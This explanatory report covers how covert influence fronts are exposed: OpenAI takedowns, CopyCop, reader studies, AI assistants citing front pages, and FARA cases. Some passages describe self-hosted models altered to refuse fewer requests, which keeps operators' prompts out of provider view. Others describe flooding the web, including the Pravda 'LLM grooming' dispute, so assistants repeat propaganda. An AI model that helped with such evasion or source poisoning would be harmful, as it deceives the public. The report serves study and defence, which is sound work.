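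Several AI-generated images had the name of a Colombian marketing company, Antpack, in their file names. After registering as a reader, The Intercept could also see comments that developers had left on an unpublished version of the site, under names that matched Antpack employees on LinkedIn.

A model made the images and some of the text, but people built the site and left their company's name, Antpack, on it. Antpack was only the design subcontractor. A defence official told The Intercept that Special Operations Command South, which runs special forces missions in the region, operated La Tilde. The command's spokesman did not confirm this and replied with the text of the About page. The shared disclosure sentence could mean that La Tilde has the same contractor as the older sites, or that a government client gave several contractors the same wording.

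If software had also built La Tilde, the site might have had no developers' comments. Similar templates may become weaker evidence, because two strangers who ask the same model for a local news site could receive nearly the same code. Tags and advertising accounts are less affected. GDIT's name was in Google's archive because GDIT had bought the advertisements, and it would have been there even if software had written every article.

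Some of these records were already becoming less useful for other reasons. Indicator warned in 2025 that privacy services and data-protection law now hide the names of many domain owners, and that content delivery networks such as Cloudflare hide a site's real server address. Platforms like Squarespace and Wix give unrelated sites similar code, and Google has changed its analytics IDs, which makes them harder to match. These changes affect both honest sites and fronts, whether people or software write the articles.

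Recent investigators have still found usable links. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Russian actor linked to new media outlet targeting Moldova* (2025) used hosting records to connect REST, an outlet that appeared before Moldova's election, to a mapping site run by the pro-Russian channel Rybar. DFRLab combined this link with other evidence. Graphika's *Glass Onion* linked 43 domains and 37 subdomains to 30 Chinese companies and three people, but the Miami Herald reported that it was unclear whether the companies' clients knew the sites were fake. As with Haimai and GDIT, the technical evidence led to the contractors, but finding the client behind them required other evidence.

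Linking also requires a second site. *Encounter* was one magazine, and a front that consists of one website may share nothing distinctive with any other. *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (2020) describes a classifier that assesses each site separately by its registration, certificate and hosting. In an early trial, it found disinformation sites that nobody had reported. The classifier can help detect a single-site front, but it does not identify the operator.

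## The records of platforms and AI companies

Even a front with a single website has to find readers. If its staff promote it on Facebook, the platform records how they log in. If they write with ChatGPT, OpenAI has a record of what they typed. Outsiders learn what these records show only if the company publishes something about them.

### What a platform sees

Readers of a Facebook page see its posts and follower count, but Facebook also knows which personal accounts manage the page, the email address or phone number behind each account, the devices and internet addresses they log in from, and the card and currency used to pay for any ads. With these records, Facebook can notice if the same laptop logs in every morning to the page of a supposed newspaper in Ohio and then to the profiles of six people who praise it.

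These matches can mislead a platform, just as shared servers can mislead outsiders, because everyone in a university library may have the same internet address. Many operators also use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country. Platforms therefore look for several matches at once, such as accounts that log in from the same devices at the same hours and all promote the same site. They can also compare new accounts with those they removed years earlier to help recognise returning operators.

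### How a takedown report is made

Platforms and AI companies publish takedown reports after removing accounts for covert influence activity. The investigations often begin with a lead from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) concerns fraud, not propaganda, but it describes the usual sequence. WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead, and OpenAI investigated, banned the users, and then passed further signals to other companies and the authorities.

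The company decides what to publish. A typical report gives the number of accounts, some sample posts, the country or organisation the company holds responsible, and an estimate of how far the material spread. It usually leaves out login records, because they contain personal data and would show operators which mistakes to correct.

Many investigators estimate how far an operation has spread using the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Ben Nimmo published it through the Brookings Institution in 2020, when he worked at Graphika. He later worked on threat intelligence at Meta and joined OpenAI in 2024.

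| Category | How far the operation spread | Example, as rated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | Comments by the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (lower end) |
| Four | Media outside social platforms | Articles by Bogus Bylines |
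| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people repeat or respond to it | Dark Clark |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | |

Investigators can usually apply the scale with public evidence, but it measures the furthest point a story reached, not how many people saw or believed it. An article with 500 readers can reach Category Five if one of them is a politician who responds, which places it above a post that a million people see on one platform, which stays in Category Two.

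Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It also reports one of the company's main conclusions, that operations that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. If OpenAI measured reach by the Breakout Scale, this conclusion is partly true by definition, because media coverage puts an operation in Category Four.

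### Peace Data

Peace Data was a left-wing news site in English and Arabic that began publishing in 2019. Its editors were invented people with computer-generated portraits, but many of its writers were real freelancers, recruited online and paid by the article, who did not know the site was a front. They wrote under their own names, so a reader who looked up an author would often have found a real journalist.

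Facebook announced on 1 September 2020 that it had removed 13 accounts and two pages connected to the site. It began investigating after the FBI told it about the network's activity elsewhere, and linked the accounts to people associated with past activity by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that had tried to influence the 2016 American election. About 14,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages, and the operators had spent around $480 on advertisements.

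The freelancers knew the people who hired them only as names in emails, so the attribution came from the FBI's information and Facebook's own records. An operator who replaced the freelancers with a language model would still need accounts to promote the site, and Facebook would still hold records of those accounts.

### Unheard Voice

Platforms have exposed Western operations too. *Unheard Voice* (2022), a report by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory that Renée DiResta co-wrote, described accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia for almost five years. Some posed as independent media outlets.

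The accounts attracted little attention. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. By follower count, the two most successful accounts in the data from Twitter were ones that openly declared their connection to the US military.

Twitter and Meta had removed the accounts and then given the researchers the accounts' content, including almost 300,000 tweets. The researchers could count likes, study the posts and reach their own conclusions about the campaign, but they did not receive the technical evidence for where it came from. Twitter named the United States and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and Meta named the United States. Three months later Meta reported links to individuals associated with the US military. Readers had to trust the companies about the campaign's origin, although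 an American company had little obvious reason to falsely accuse its own country's armed forces.

### The International Burke Institute

Platforms have records of what an operator publishes and how the account behaves, while AI companies can see the instructions the operator gave their language models before publication.

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that people in Russia had used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute. Investigators had started with AI-generated social media posts, which led them to the institute's website. The site, registered in February 2025, gave a street address in Israel, claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and published a "sovereignty index" that cast Russia in a favourable light.

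Outsiders could check much of the case. For *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contacted people on the list of experts. The site carried a real article by Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, but she had no association with the institute. Another listed author first learned that the site was using her name when Fortune asked her. Two of the experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute was founded. The site also claimed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Brandt, who works there, writes that none of them had heard of the institute and that UNICEF denied being its partner.

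The prompts revealed connections that these checks could not. One user wrote posts about the institute and also wrote in German for *Lahme Ente* ("lame duck"), a Telegram channel that attacked Ukraine and the German government. A second user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, one of which posed as an American outlet. This user also repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise the channels' activity in Russian. An attentive reader might have noticed that some of the channels shared the institute's posts, but only OpenAI could see that the same people worked on both.

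OpenAI also told Meta, which disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. According to Brandt, Meta found that the operators had tried to post fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites.

#### The institute's reply

The institute issued a statement in response to an article in *Le Monde* about OpenAI's findings. *The Jerusalem Post* quotes it as saying that the institute publishes original research and gives full attribution for the work in its library. The institute said it chose Israel as a natural setting for independent thought. It also argued that when third parties cite its work, this "does not, in itself, constitute evidence of cooperation, coordination" or funding.

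That argument is sound in general, since a Russian user could promote an Israeli institute without its knowledge. But OpenAI also found that the users in Russia had written replies that the institute's Substack account then posted. Someone with access to that account was therefore working with them or was one of them.

The statement did not address UNICEF's denial and carries no person's name. Someone read OpenAI's findings closely, because the site later changed the byline on an article about migration from Kate Howell, the Australian food scientist, to Kate Hooper, one of the people who had written it.

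It is less certain who was in charge of the institute. A handful of real people in Israel seem to have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. They could have been founders, hired representatives or unwitting enthusiasts. OpenAI had evidence about who wrote the institute's promotional posts, but it published none about who paid for the website.

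### Dark Clark

The Social Research Center, the Latin American research organisation mentioned earlier, was much harder to recognise as a front. It presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in the region and on relations between India and Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was an invented person, and OpenAI named the operation Dark Clark after her.

*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators used Clark's name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Most of the checks in earlier sections would have had trouble exposing such an organisation, because its researchers were real, people wrote most of the text, and few readers would suspect Russian propaganda in an article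 on the Indian diaspora.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, exposed the centre through the operators' reports to an unknown superior. They used ChatGPT mainly to write these reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models for campaign material. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, explains that the reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire. OpenAI inferred that the Russians were probably running the centre, since an outside observer or an ordinary employee would not be making such decisions.

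Investigators needed a leak to read the Social Design Agency's plans and reports, but Dark Clark's operators typed theirs into an American company's service. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators were using AI as a shortcut, as many people do at work, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

In an earlier case, members of a Chinese operation called Sneer Review used ChatGPT to write a performance review that described how they had set up and run the operation. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) quotes OpenAI's finding that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the procedures in the review.

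#### Checking the operators' claims

Such reports need the same caution as the Social Design Agency's. Dark Clark's operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as the regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools apparently complied and sent back photographs.

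Outside evidence supported part of this boast. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a report by the Peruvian outlet *Extra* on one such school event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. Because of that response, OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, the highest rating it had given to any operation it disrupted.

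The operators also made fake audio clips. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

OpenAI found that in other claims the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, which makes them harder to identify. For example, they claimed credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigations had linked that story to Politology, a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late Russian oligarch behind the Internet Research Agency. The operators may have belonged to Politology, or they may have claimed its successes as their own to impress a superior. They also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation, but a competitor might do the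 same. OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to any specific organisation.

In July 2026 the research group INPACT published subscription invoices for ChatGPT and Claude that it tied to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic. Lautman notes that INPACT's investigation did not establish a connection to Dark Clark. OpenAI could look for one by comparing the ChatGPT invoices with its records for the accounts it banned, but nobody outside the company can.

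#### How much of it was AI

OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, said that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. OpenAI compared the Social Research Center to Peace Data because both hired real people who did not know whom they were working for.

This is a fair description of what OpenAI saw, but OpenAI saw only the work that went through its own models. The operators may have used other companies' software for the rest. In October 2025 OpenAI described an operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. If so, each provider had only part of the evidence.

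### CopyCop

An operator that runs a model on its own computers leaves no prompts with any provider. Recorded Future (2025) found evidence that CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, does this with "uncensored" models based on Llama 3, meaning models altered to refuse fewer requests. Meta released Llama 3 for anyone to download and cannot see what people ask these copies to write.

CopyCop is also much larger than the fronts OpenAI has described. Recorded Future reported in 2025 that the network had added more than 300 sites that year, 94 of them aimed at Germany. The others included fictional news outlets for American, French and Canadian readers and a fake fact-checking organisation that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for the same network, although other researchers may define the network differently.

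Recorded Future had no prompts to request from a provider, so it had to rely on what the CopyCop network had made public. In 2024 it found that the network had registered 120 websites between 10 and 12 May, which suggested central control. The network also had more than 1,000 author profiles.

John Mark Dougan's name came from an older site, DCWeekly, which he reportedly owned. The *New York Times* had connected a newer group of sites, with names resembling those of defunct American newspapers, to remnants of the Internet Research Agency, but Recorded Future (2024) found no evidence for that connection apart from the promotion of a foundation that Prigozhin had once financed. Dougan publicly denied that the sites were a Russian influence operation but said that he owned the domains, which confirmed who controlled them but not who was funding them.

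The US Treasury answered that second question in December 2024, when it announced sanctions and described a server that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, had built to run AI tools and host their output. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had helped pay for the server, the rent of the apartment that housed it, and at least 100 websites. The EU sanctioned Dougan himself on 15 December 2025, according to Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026).

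In November 2026, two and a half years after Recorded Future's first report on CopyCop, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the files confirm the think tank financed his work. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), published by The Insider, examines the same archive of correspondence.

CopyCop kept its prompts away from AI companies by running its own model, but this created other things to trace, including a machine, an apartment and the payments for both. Recorded Future could not see the rent payments from outside. The Treasury presumably relied on intelligence sources, and the journalists relied on hacked material.

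### How far to trust a takedown report

Outsiders could check only some of the evidence in these reports. They could compare the Burke Institute's articles with the originals or ask the listed experts whether they had joined, but they could not check that the ChatGPT users were in Russia. OpenAI mentions that the users wrote in Russian and used VPNs, but neither fact shows where a user is. OpenAI presumably had other evidence, and it rated its own conclusion "very likely".

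Sometimes a company also withholds details that would help outsiders check what it has disclosed. OpenAI did not name the outlets that had published the Iranian operation's articles, so reporters had to find them.

Selection bias is harder to correct for, because outsiders do not know how many cases OpenAI saw but did not publish. It reported thirty operations in two and a half years, or one a month. If a commercial model wrote the articles on the 37 American sites, its provider may still have the prompts but might be reluctant to expose a domestic political group that could soon be in power.

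A company can also have a stake in the subject it reports on. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two groups of users connected to China. The first wrote posts claiming that AI data centres were raising American families' electricity prices. The second criticised US tariffs and had links to accounts that apparently targeted OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI called those claims entirely false. Bloomberg noted in *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) that the report echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry.

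OpenAI depends on data centres, so it benefits if people who oppose them look like tools of a foreign government. The Chinese accounts may well have been what OpenAI described, but their existence does not show how much of the opposition came from China. People who pay American electricity bills have their own reasons to object. A company's report is more convincing when its conclusion is inconvenient for the company, or when independent researchers receive the underlying posts, as they did for *Unheard Voice*.

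### What changed in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now publish more about influence operations than they did a few years ago. OpenAI's earlier reports mostly collected many cases in one document, as did *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* in February 2026. From July to October, OpenAI also published separate investigations, some within a few months of the events. Brandt wants AI companies to make such reporting routine, as social media companies did over the previous decade, because it gives journalists and researchers leads they could not find themselves.

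Some of the arrangements that helped expose the older fronts have disappeared. The Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff in 2024. That August, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to follow how posts spread, and offered a replacement with more restricted access. X no longer gives researchers the archives of removed accounts that Twitter used to release. In February 2025 the US Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had worked with platforms on foreign operations. Facebook found Peace Data through an FBI tip, so a similar front might now go unnoticed for longer.

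In the EU, by contrast, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from very large platforms since 29 October 2025, under the Digital Services Act. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements. A better archive could have shown whether someone had paid to promote Entorno Diario's posts.

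Researchers can use the European right of access only to study risks in the EU, and a platform can object that a request would endanger security or reveal trade secrets. The right would have helped little against Dark Clark, whose main targets were in Latin America and whose most revealing records were reports that its operators had typed into ChatGPT.

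## What readers notice

Every front has to show its articles to readers, who far outnumber investigators but cannot look up login records or prompts. A reader can help expose a front by sensing that something is wrong, by naming the operator, or by getting someone with evidence to act. Readers who do one of these often fail at the others. John Allan of the *Canberra Times* sensed that Forum World Features was one-sided, but he never learned who paid for it. Nathan Calvin did not know who ran The Wire by Acutus either, but he sent a screenshot to Tyler Johnston, who could read the site's code.

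### Ninety readers of Metric Media

The best evidence on how far readers' suspicions go is an audience study by the Tow Center (2022). In June 2021, its researchers asked 90 people to each use one of 73 local-looking news sites for six days and keep a diary. All the sites were linked to Metric Media. The participants knew only that the study was about emerging local news websites, and none had seen their site before.

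| What participants did | Approximate number out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Disliked the site by the end | More than 60 |
| Saw a conservative slant on the first visit | 12 |
| Saw a conservative slant by the end | 30 |
| Suspected that a partisan organisation ran the site | 15 |
| Looked for the owner before the researchers asked them to | 30 |
| Found earlier reports about the network | Fewer than 12 |

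Participants disliked the sites mostly for nonpolitical reasons, complaining that the homepage never changed and that the site ignored major local stories. On the day Derek Chauvin, the police officer who murdered George Floyd, was sentenced, a woman in Minnesota found nothing about it on her site. An operator with a language model could fix both problems cheaply, which would leave many of these readers with little to complain about.

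Other clues depended on local knowledge. A participant in Traverse City, Michigan, called the name of her site, North Michigan News, a dead giveaway, because people there say "northern Michigan". She also thought everything on it was slanted against the state's Democratic governor.

The automated articles made some participants suspicious and reassured others, who took lists of donations and expiring licences as a sign of neutrality. Several people who trusted their site still trusted it after searching for its owner and finding nobody. One took the publisher's nonprofit status as proof that it had no political agenda.

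Two participants looked up the domain registrations of their sites, which belonged to a related network, and found that the owner was an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest lobbying organisation.

The sample was small and does not represent the public. The researchers chose people interested in local news and paid attention to what they wrote, so ordinary visitors would probably notice less.

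Teaching people what to look for may not help much. Harvey's *Pink slime alert* describes an experiment led by Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, in which participants saw both real local news sites and algorithmically produced ones. Without help, 46% preferred the algorithmic site, compared with 41% of those given a tip sheet on checking bylines and ownership. Those given the tip sheet did use it, so some may have recognised the automated site and liked it anyway, perhaps because it had fewer intrusive advertisements. Harvey gives no sample size, so it is hard to tell whether the five-point difference is due to chance.

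### How many people visit

Few people get the chance to become suspicious of partisan sites that pose as local news, because few visit them. Local News Initiative's *As 'pink slime' aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023) reports on a Stanford study of American adults' web browsing in the months around the 2020 election. Only 3.7% had visited one of these "pink slime" sites, compared with 36.4% who had visited a real local news site and 39.1% who had visited a known misinformation site. The heaviest reader of pink slime in the data had opened ten articles. Well over half of the sites' output was automated stories on subjects such as petrol prices, and nobody in the data had read any of those.

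The study covered only websites, and only the period before the network began mailing printed newspapers to voters. It could not measure stories that spread elsewhere. In May 2022 one of Metric Media's sites, West Cook News, falsely reported that a high school near Chicago was introducing race-based grading. The story went viral and national conservative outlets picked it up, although the school denied it.

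The school could tell that the West Cook News story was false without being a regular reader. People whom an article describes or quotes are often better placed than its readers to spot a problem, because they know what they did and said, and automation may give them more to object to. Russell and colleagues checked 200 American newspaper articles, 100 that a detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong date, in 41 of the first group and five of the second. But these were ordinary newspapers, so an invented quotation is evidence of careless automation and not of a hidden operator.

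### Recognising AI-written news

Most people seem to be poor at telling whether software wrote an article. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 participants to rate short news texts on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. Participants gave human texts nearly the same average score as texts from six language models, including small models that anyone can download.

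This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the 2,318 ratings followed the same split, only about 46 were of human texts, and the study could have missed a difference of up to a third of a standard deviation. The figures also conflict. The paper describes 1,054 people each rating at least five texts, which would have produced more than 5,000 ratings, not 2,318. The finding that accuracy falls after about 30 texts therefore needs confirmation. *Industrialized Deception* (2026), by the same team, reports that people who were more suspicious were no more accurate.

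A smaller and more careful experiment found that people who often use language models for writing are much better at recognising AI-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine people to judge English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at about four out of five. The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

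Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One of the five missed all 30 articles that a model had written with instructions to sound human. The experts also relied on words that the models of 2024 overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", and newer models may overuse different ones. Still, a site with thousands of visitors probably has a few who can recognise AI text, and any one of them could start an inquiry.

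### DCWeekly before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared a real front's articles from before and after it adopted AI. The front was DCWeekly, which posed as an American news site and belonged to the Russian operation associated with John Mark Dougan. Until 20 September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From then on it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The team analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The BBC exposed the site that December, with help from the Clemson University centre where two of the co-authors, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, work.

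DCWeekly's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slowed for two months before the change, so the researchers compared it with the busier period before that. They could not rule out that the operator had changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

They also reported a wider range of topics. A program estimated what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those shares:

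H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and high for an even mixture. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. With natural logarithms, that is like going from 1.3 equally weighted topics per article to 1.6.

This measures how much a typical article mixes topics, not how many topics the site covers. A site with 28 articles, each on a single, different topic, would score zero. The new sources are better evidence that the site's range widened, since the operator could now take stories from mainstream outlets and have the model add the slant. The emphasis also changed. A classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 for whether they mentioned guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The increase remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

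To find out whether readers reacted differently, Wack and colleagues showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten chosen at random from each period, and analysed 880 responses. Participants rated how far they agreed with the article's main claim, a measure largely taken from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, an earlier experiment by Goldstein and colleagues. Articles from both periods increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the website about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

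The switch to AI gave readers no obvious new reason for suspicion, even though the model was far weaker than today's. But this result rests on only 20 articles about one subject, and the survey participants read what they were given, unlike website visitors, who can leave.

Some articles gave readers an obvious reason for suspicion because the model had added notes about its instructions. In one, it wrote that the article favoured Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats negatively. Wack and colleagues used the first of these notes to date when the site began using the model. Any reader who saw such a note had direct evidence of the site's purpose, but not of who ran it.

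### Community Notes and chatbot checks

Social platforms give readers ways to question suspicious posts. On X, volunteers can write a Community Note that adds context to a post. The note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but a note can't appear unless enough contributors are interested in rating it. Volunteers can also cite only evidence that is already public. Users can also ask Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post is true.

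Readers rarely used Grok to check Entorno Diario, one of the Pentagon-linked sites that DiResta traced. The site attracted about 31 Grok checks from 24 users, or one for every 1.8 million views. One user worked through four posts with Grok's help to dispute the claim that Chinese demand was driving deforestation in Bolivia. Another asked who was paying to advertise the post.

Readers were better at recognizing propaganda than at identifying its source. A Community Note on an Entorno Diario post blamed bot farms run by a government's defenders. An Al-Fassel reader asked Grok three times whether the site was "Zionist". DiResta found only one user across the whole network who correctly named the US government as the funder.

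In the replies she reviewed, Grok never did. It fact-checked each post, and the claims were mostly true. A reader could have checked the facts in every article about China without learning that the site never seemed to publish a favourable one, or that a defence contractor was buying its advertisements.

Asking the chatbot who owned Al-Fassel might have worked better, because the site's About page stated that the US government funded it. If a front disclosed nothing, a chatbot could not identify its owner until an investigator had published the answer.

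### When an assistant does the reading

Increasingly, people ask an AI assistant a question and never open the pages behind the answer. The assistant searches the web and summarises the pages it finds, usually with links. These users do not see the unchanging homepage, the missing bylines or the odd name that put off the Tow Center's participants.

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four AI assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the 19,154 cited pages that they could check, the detector Pangram classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was about 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

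The 16% is probably too low. Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If all of those articles were AI-written and Pangram missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. Two-thirds of the 1,754 domains with at least one AI-written page had only one, so blocking a few large sites would not remove many of these pages. About 9% of the answers had no citations, which left the user with no page to inspect.

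But a high share of AI text does not mean an assistant is more likely to cite fronts. Gemini had twice ChatGPT's share, yet in NPR's test ChatGPT cited the network behind the Kalamazoo Beacon and Gemini did not.

#### The Pravda network

Researchers disagree about why assistants repeat a front's material. The main dispute concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in many languages. VIGINUM described the network in *Portal Kombat*. Because the sites have few human readers, some researchers suspected that the operator was trying to influence language models by flooding the web, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

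In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network in about a third of their responses. Some of its prompts were neutral questions, but others assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a smaller test of four chatbots. Only 5% of the responses repeated false claims, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to warn that the information was disputed. The researchers blamed data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so an assistant searching for an answer finds mainly the propaganda.

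The two results are compatible. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread and included hostile prompts, so its figure measures how chatbots respond to a deliberately hard test, not how often ordinary users would encounter Pravda's material. If volume alone were enough to explain the citations, assistants should cite Pravda even on subjects that reputable outlets have covered thoroughly. If gaps in reputable coverage are the cause, the citations should cluster around obscure questions and become rarer once reporters have written about the subject.

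NPR's 2026 test concerned a different network, but it fits the second explanation fairly well, because few outlets write about little-known congressional candidates. A gap in coverage cannot be the whole cause, though. Gemini answered questions about the same candidates without using the network, so how an assistant selects its sources evidently matters too.

An operator can also exploit gaps in coverage deliberately, by looking for questions that few others have answered and publishing pages to match. A paid-article network did much the same, and Tang and colleagues found its work in the citations of nine assistants. Better reporting would fill some of these gaps, but an automated publisher can find new ones faster than a newsroom can.

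### Tips from a page that few people open

Some of what readers notice does not depend on how an article was made. A resident knows what people call the region, and a headteacher knows whether the school has changed its grading. Such people will still be suspicious of a fully automated front that gets these things wrong or keeps promoting the same candidate, but only if they see its articles.

An operator who spreads the same audience over more sites makes it less likely that a reader will tip off a reporter about any particular one. Drew Chapin's 17 sites had 44,000 visitors in all. If one visitor in 10,000 became suspicious and told a reporter, the chance of at least one tip would be about 99% for the 17 sites together, 23% for a site with the average of about 2,600 visitors, and 5% for a site with 500. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but any fixed rate gives the same pattern.

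AI assistants let a front influence many people who never see its pages and so are unlikely to report it. If ChatGPT summarises a page for 100,000 people and 500 of them click the link, the page has 500 readers who might report it. The other 99,500 might still notice that an answer is wrong, but they would probably complain about ChatGPT.

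## Disclosure laws and regulators

Usually nobody has to tell a reader who owns a suspected front, but disclosure laws require an owner, a payer or an agent to make a statement. True statements go on record, and making a false statement or none is an offence that is much easier to prove than propaganda. American prosecutors won convictions against the officers of Bookniga, the Soviet book distributor, for omissions from a registration statement, without having to show that anything in *Moscow News* was untrue.

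### Foreign agents

The Bookniga case fell under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938. Congress hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter foreign propaganda, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*. Anyone who does political work in the United States as the agent of a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department and regularly disclose the relationship, the activities, and the money received and spent. The principal can be a foreign government, company or private individual. Agents must also label the material they distribute. The Act exempts news organisations that are at least 80% American-owned, unless a foreign principal finances or controls them.

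A second law, section 951 of the federal criminal code, applies only to agents of foreign governments and officials, who must notify the Attorney General before they act. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, a September 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that section 951 has no registration system and is mainly a basis for prosecution. Registering under FARA counts as notifying the Attorney General.

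Prosecutors used section 951 against Eileen Wang, who ran U.S. News Center with Yaoning "Mike" Sun. The site presented itself as a news source for the Chinese American community in southern California. According to the Justice Department's *Arcadia, California, Mayor Federally Charged with Acting as Illegal Agent*, a Chinese official sent pre-written articles to a group chat in June 2021, including one that denied genocide and forced labour in Xinjiang. Wang posted it minutes later and replied with the link, and the others in the chat did the same. "So fast, thank you everyone," the official wrote. In August she edited another article at an official's request, then sent a screenshot showing 15,128 views.

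Wang had become mayor of Arcadia by the time she agreed to plead guilty in May 2026. Sun is serving a four-year sentence. Wang's offence was to follow Chinese officials' orders in the United States without notifying the Attorney General, and the messages showed who had given the orders. A sincere supporter of Beijing could legally have published the same articles. The charge came more than three years after the period it covered, too late to help the site's readers.

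Prosecutors have more difficulty with people who stay abroad. In September 2024 they charged Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT, with conspiring to violate FARA. According to the indictment, nearly $10 million had gone to an unnamed Tennessee company for videos by American commentators. Reporters recognised the company as Tenet Media from the description, and it closed within days. The commentators said they had not known of RT's involvement. The law firm Caplin & Drysdale, which tracks FARA cases, lists both defendants as still at large, but the indictment exposed the front without a trial.

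The Justice Department can also send a letter telling an organisation to register. It gave AJ+, a social media channel belonging to the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, 30 days to do so. Caplin & Drysdale's *FARA Enforcement Update* says the AJ+ letter appears to be the only one that led to neither a registration nor a lawsuit. Letters therefore seem to work well, but the department can only write to an agent it has already identified. FARA also does not apply if the operator is American, even if their identity is hidden.

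### The Katzenbach policy

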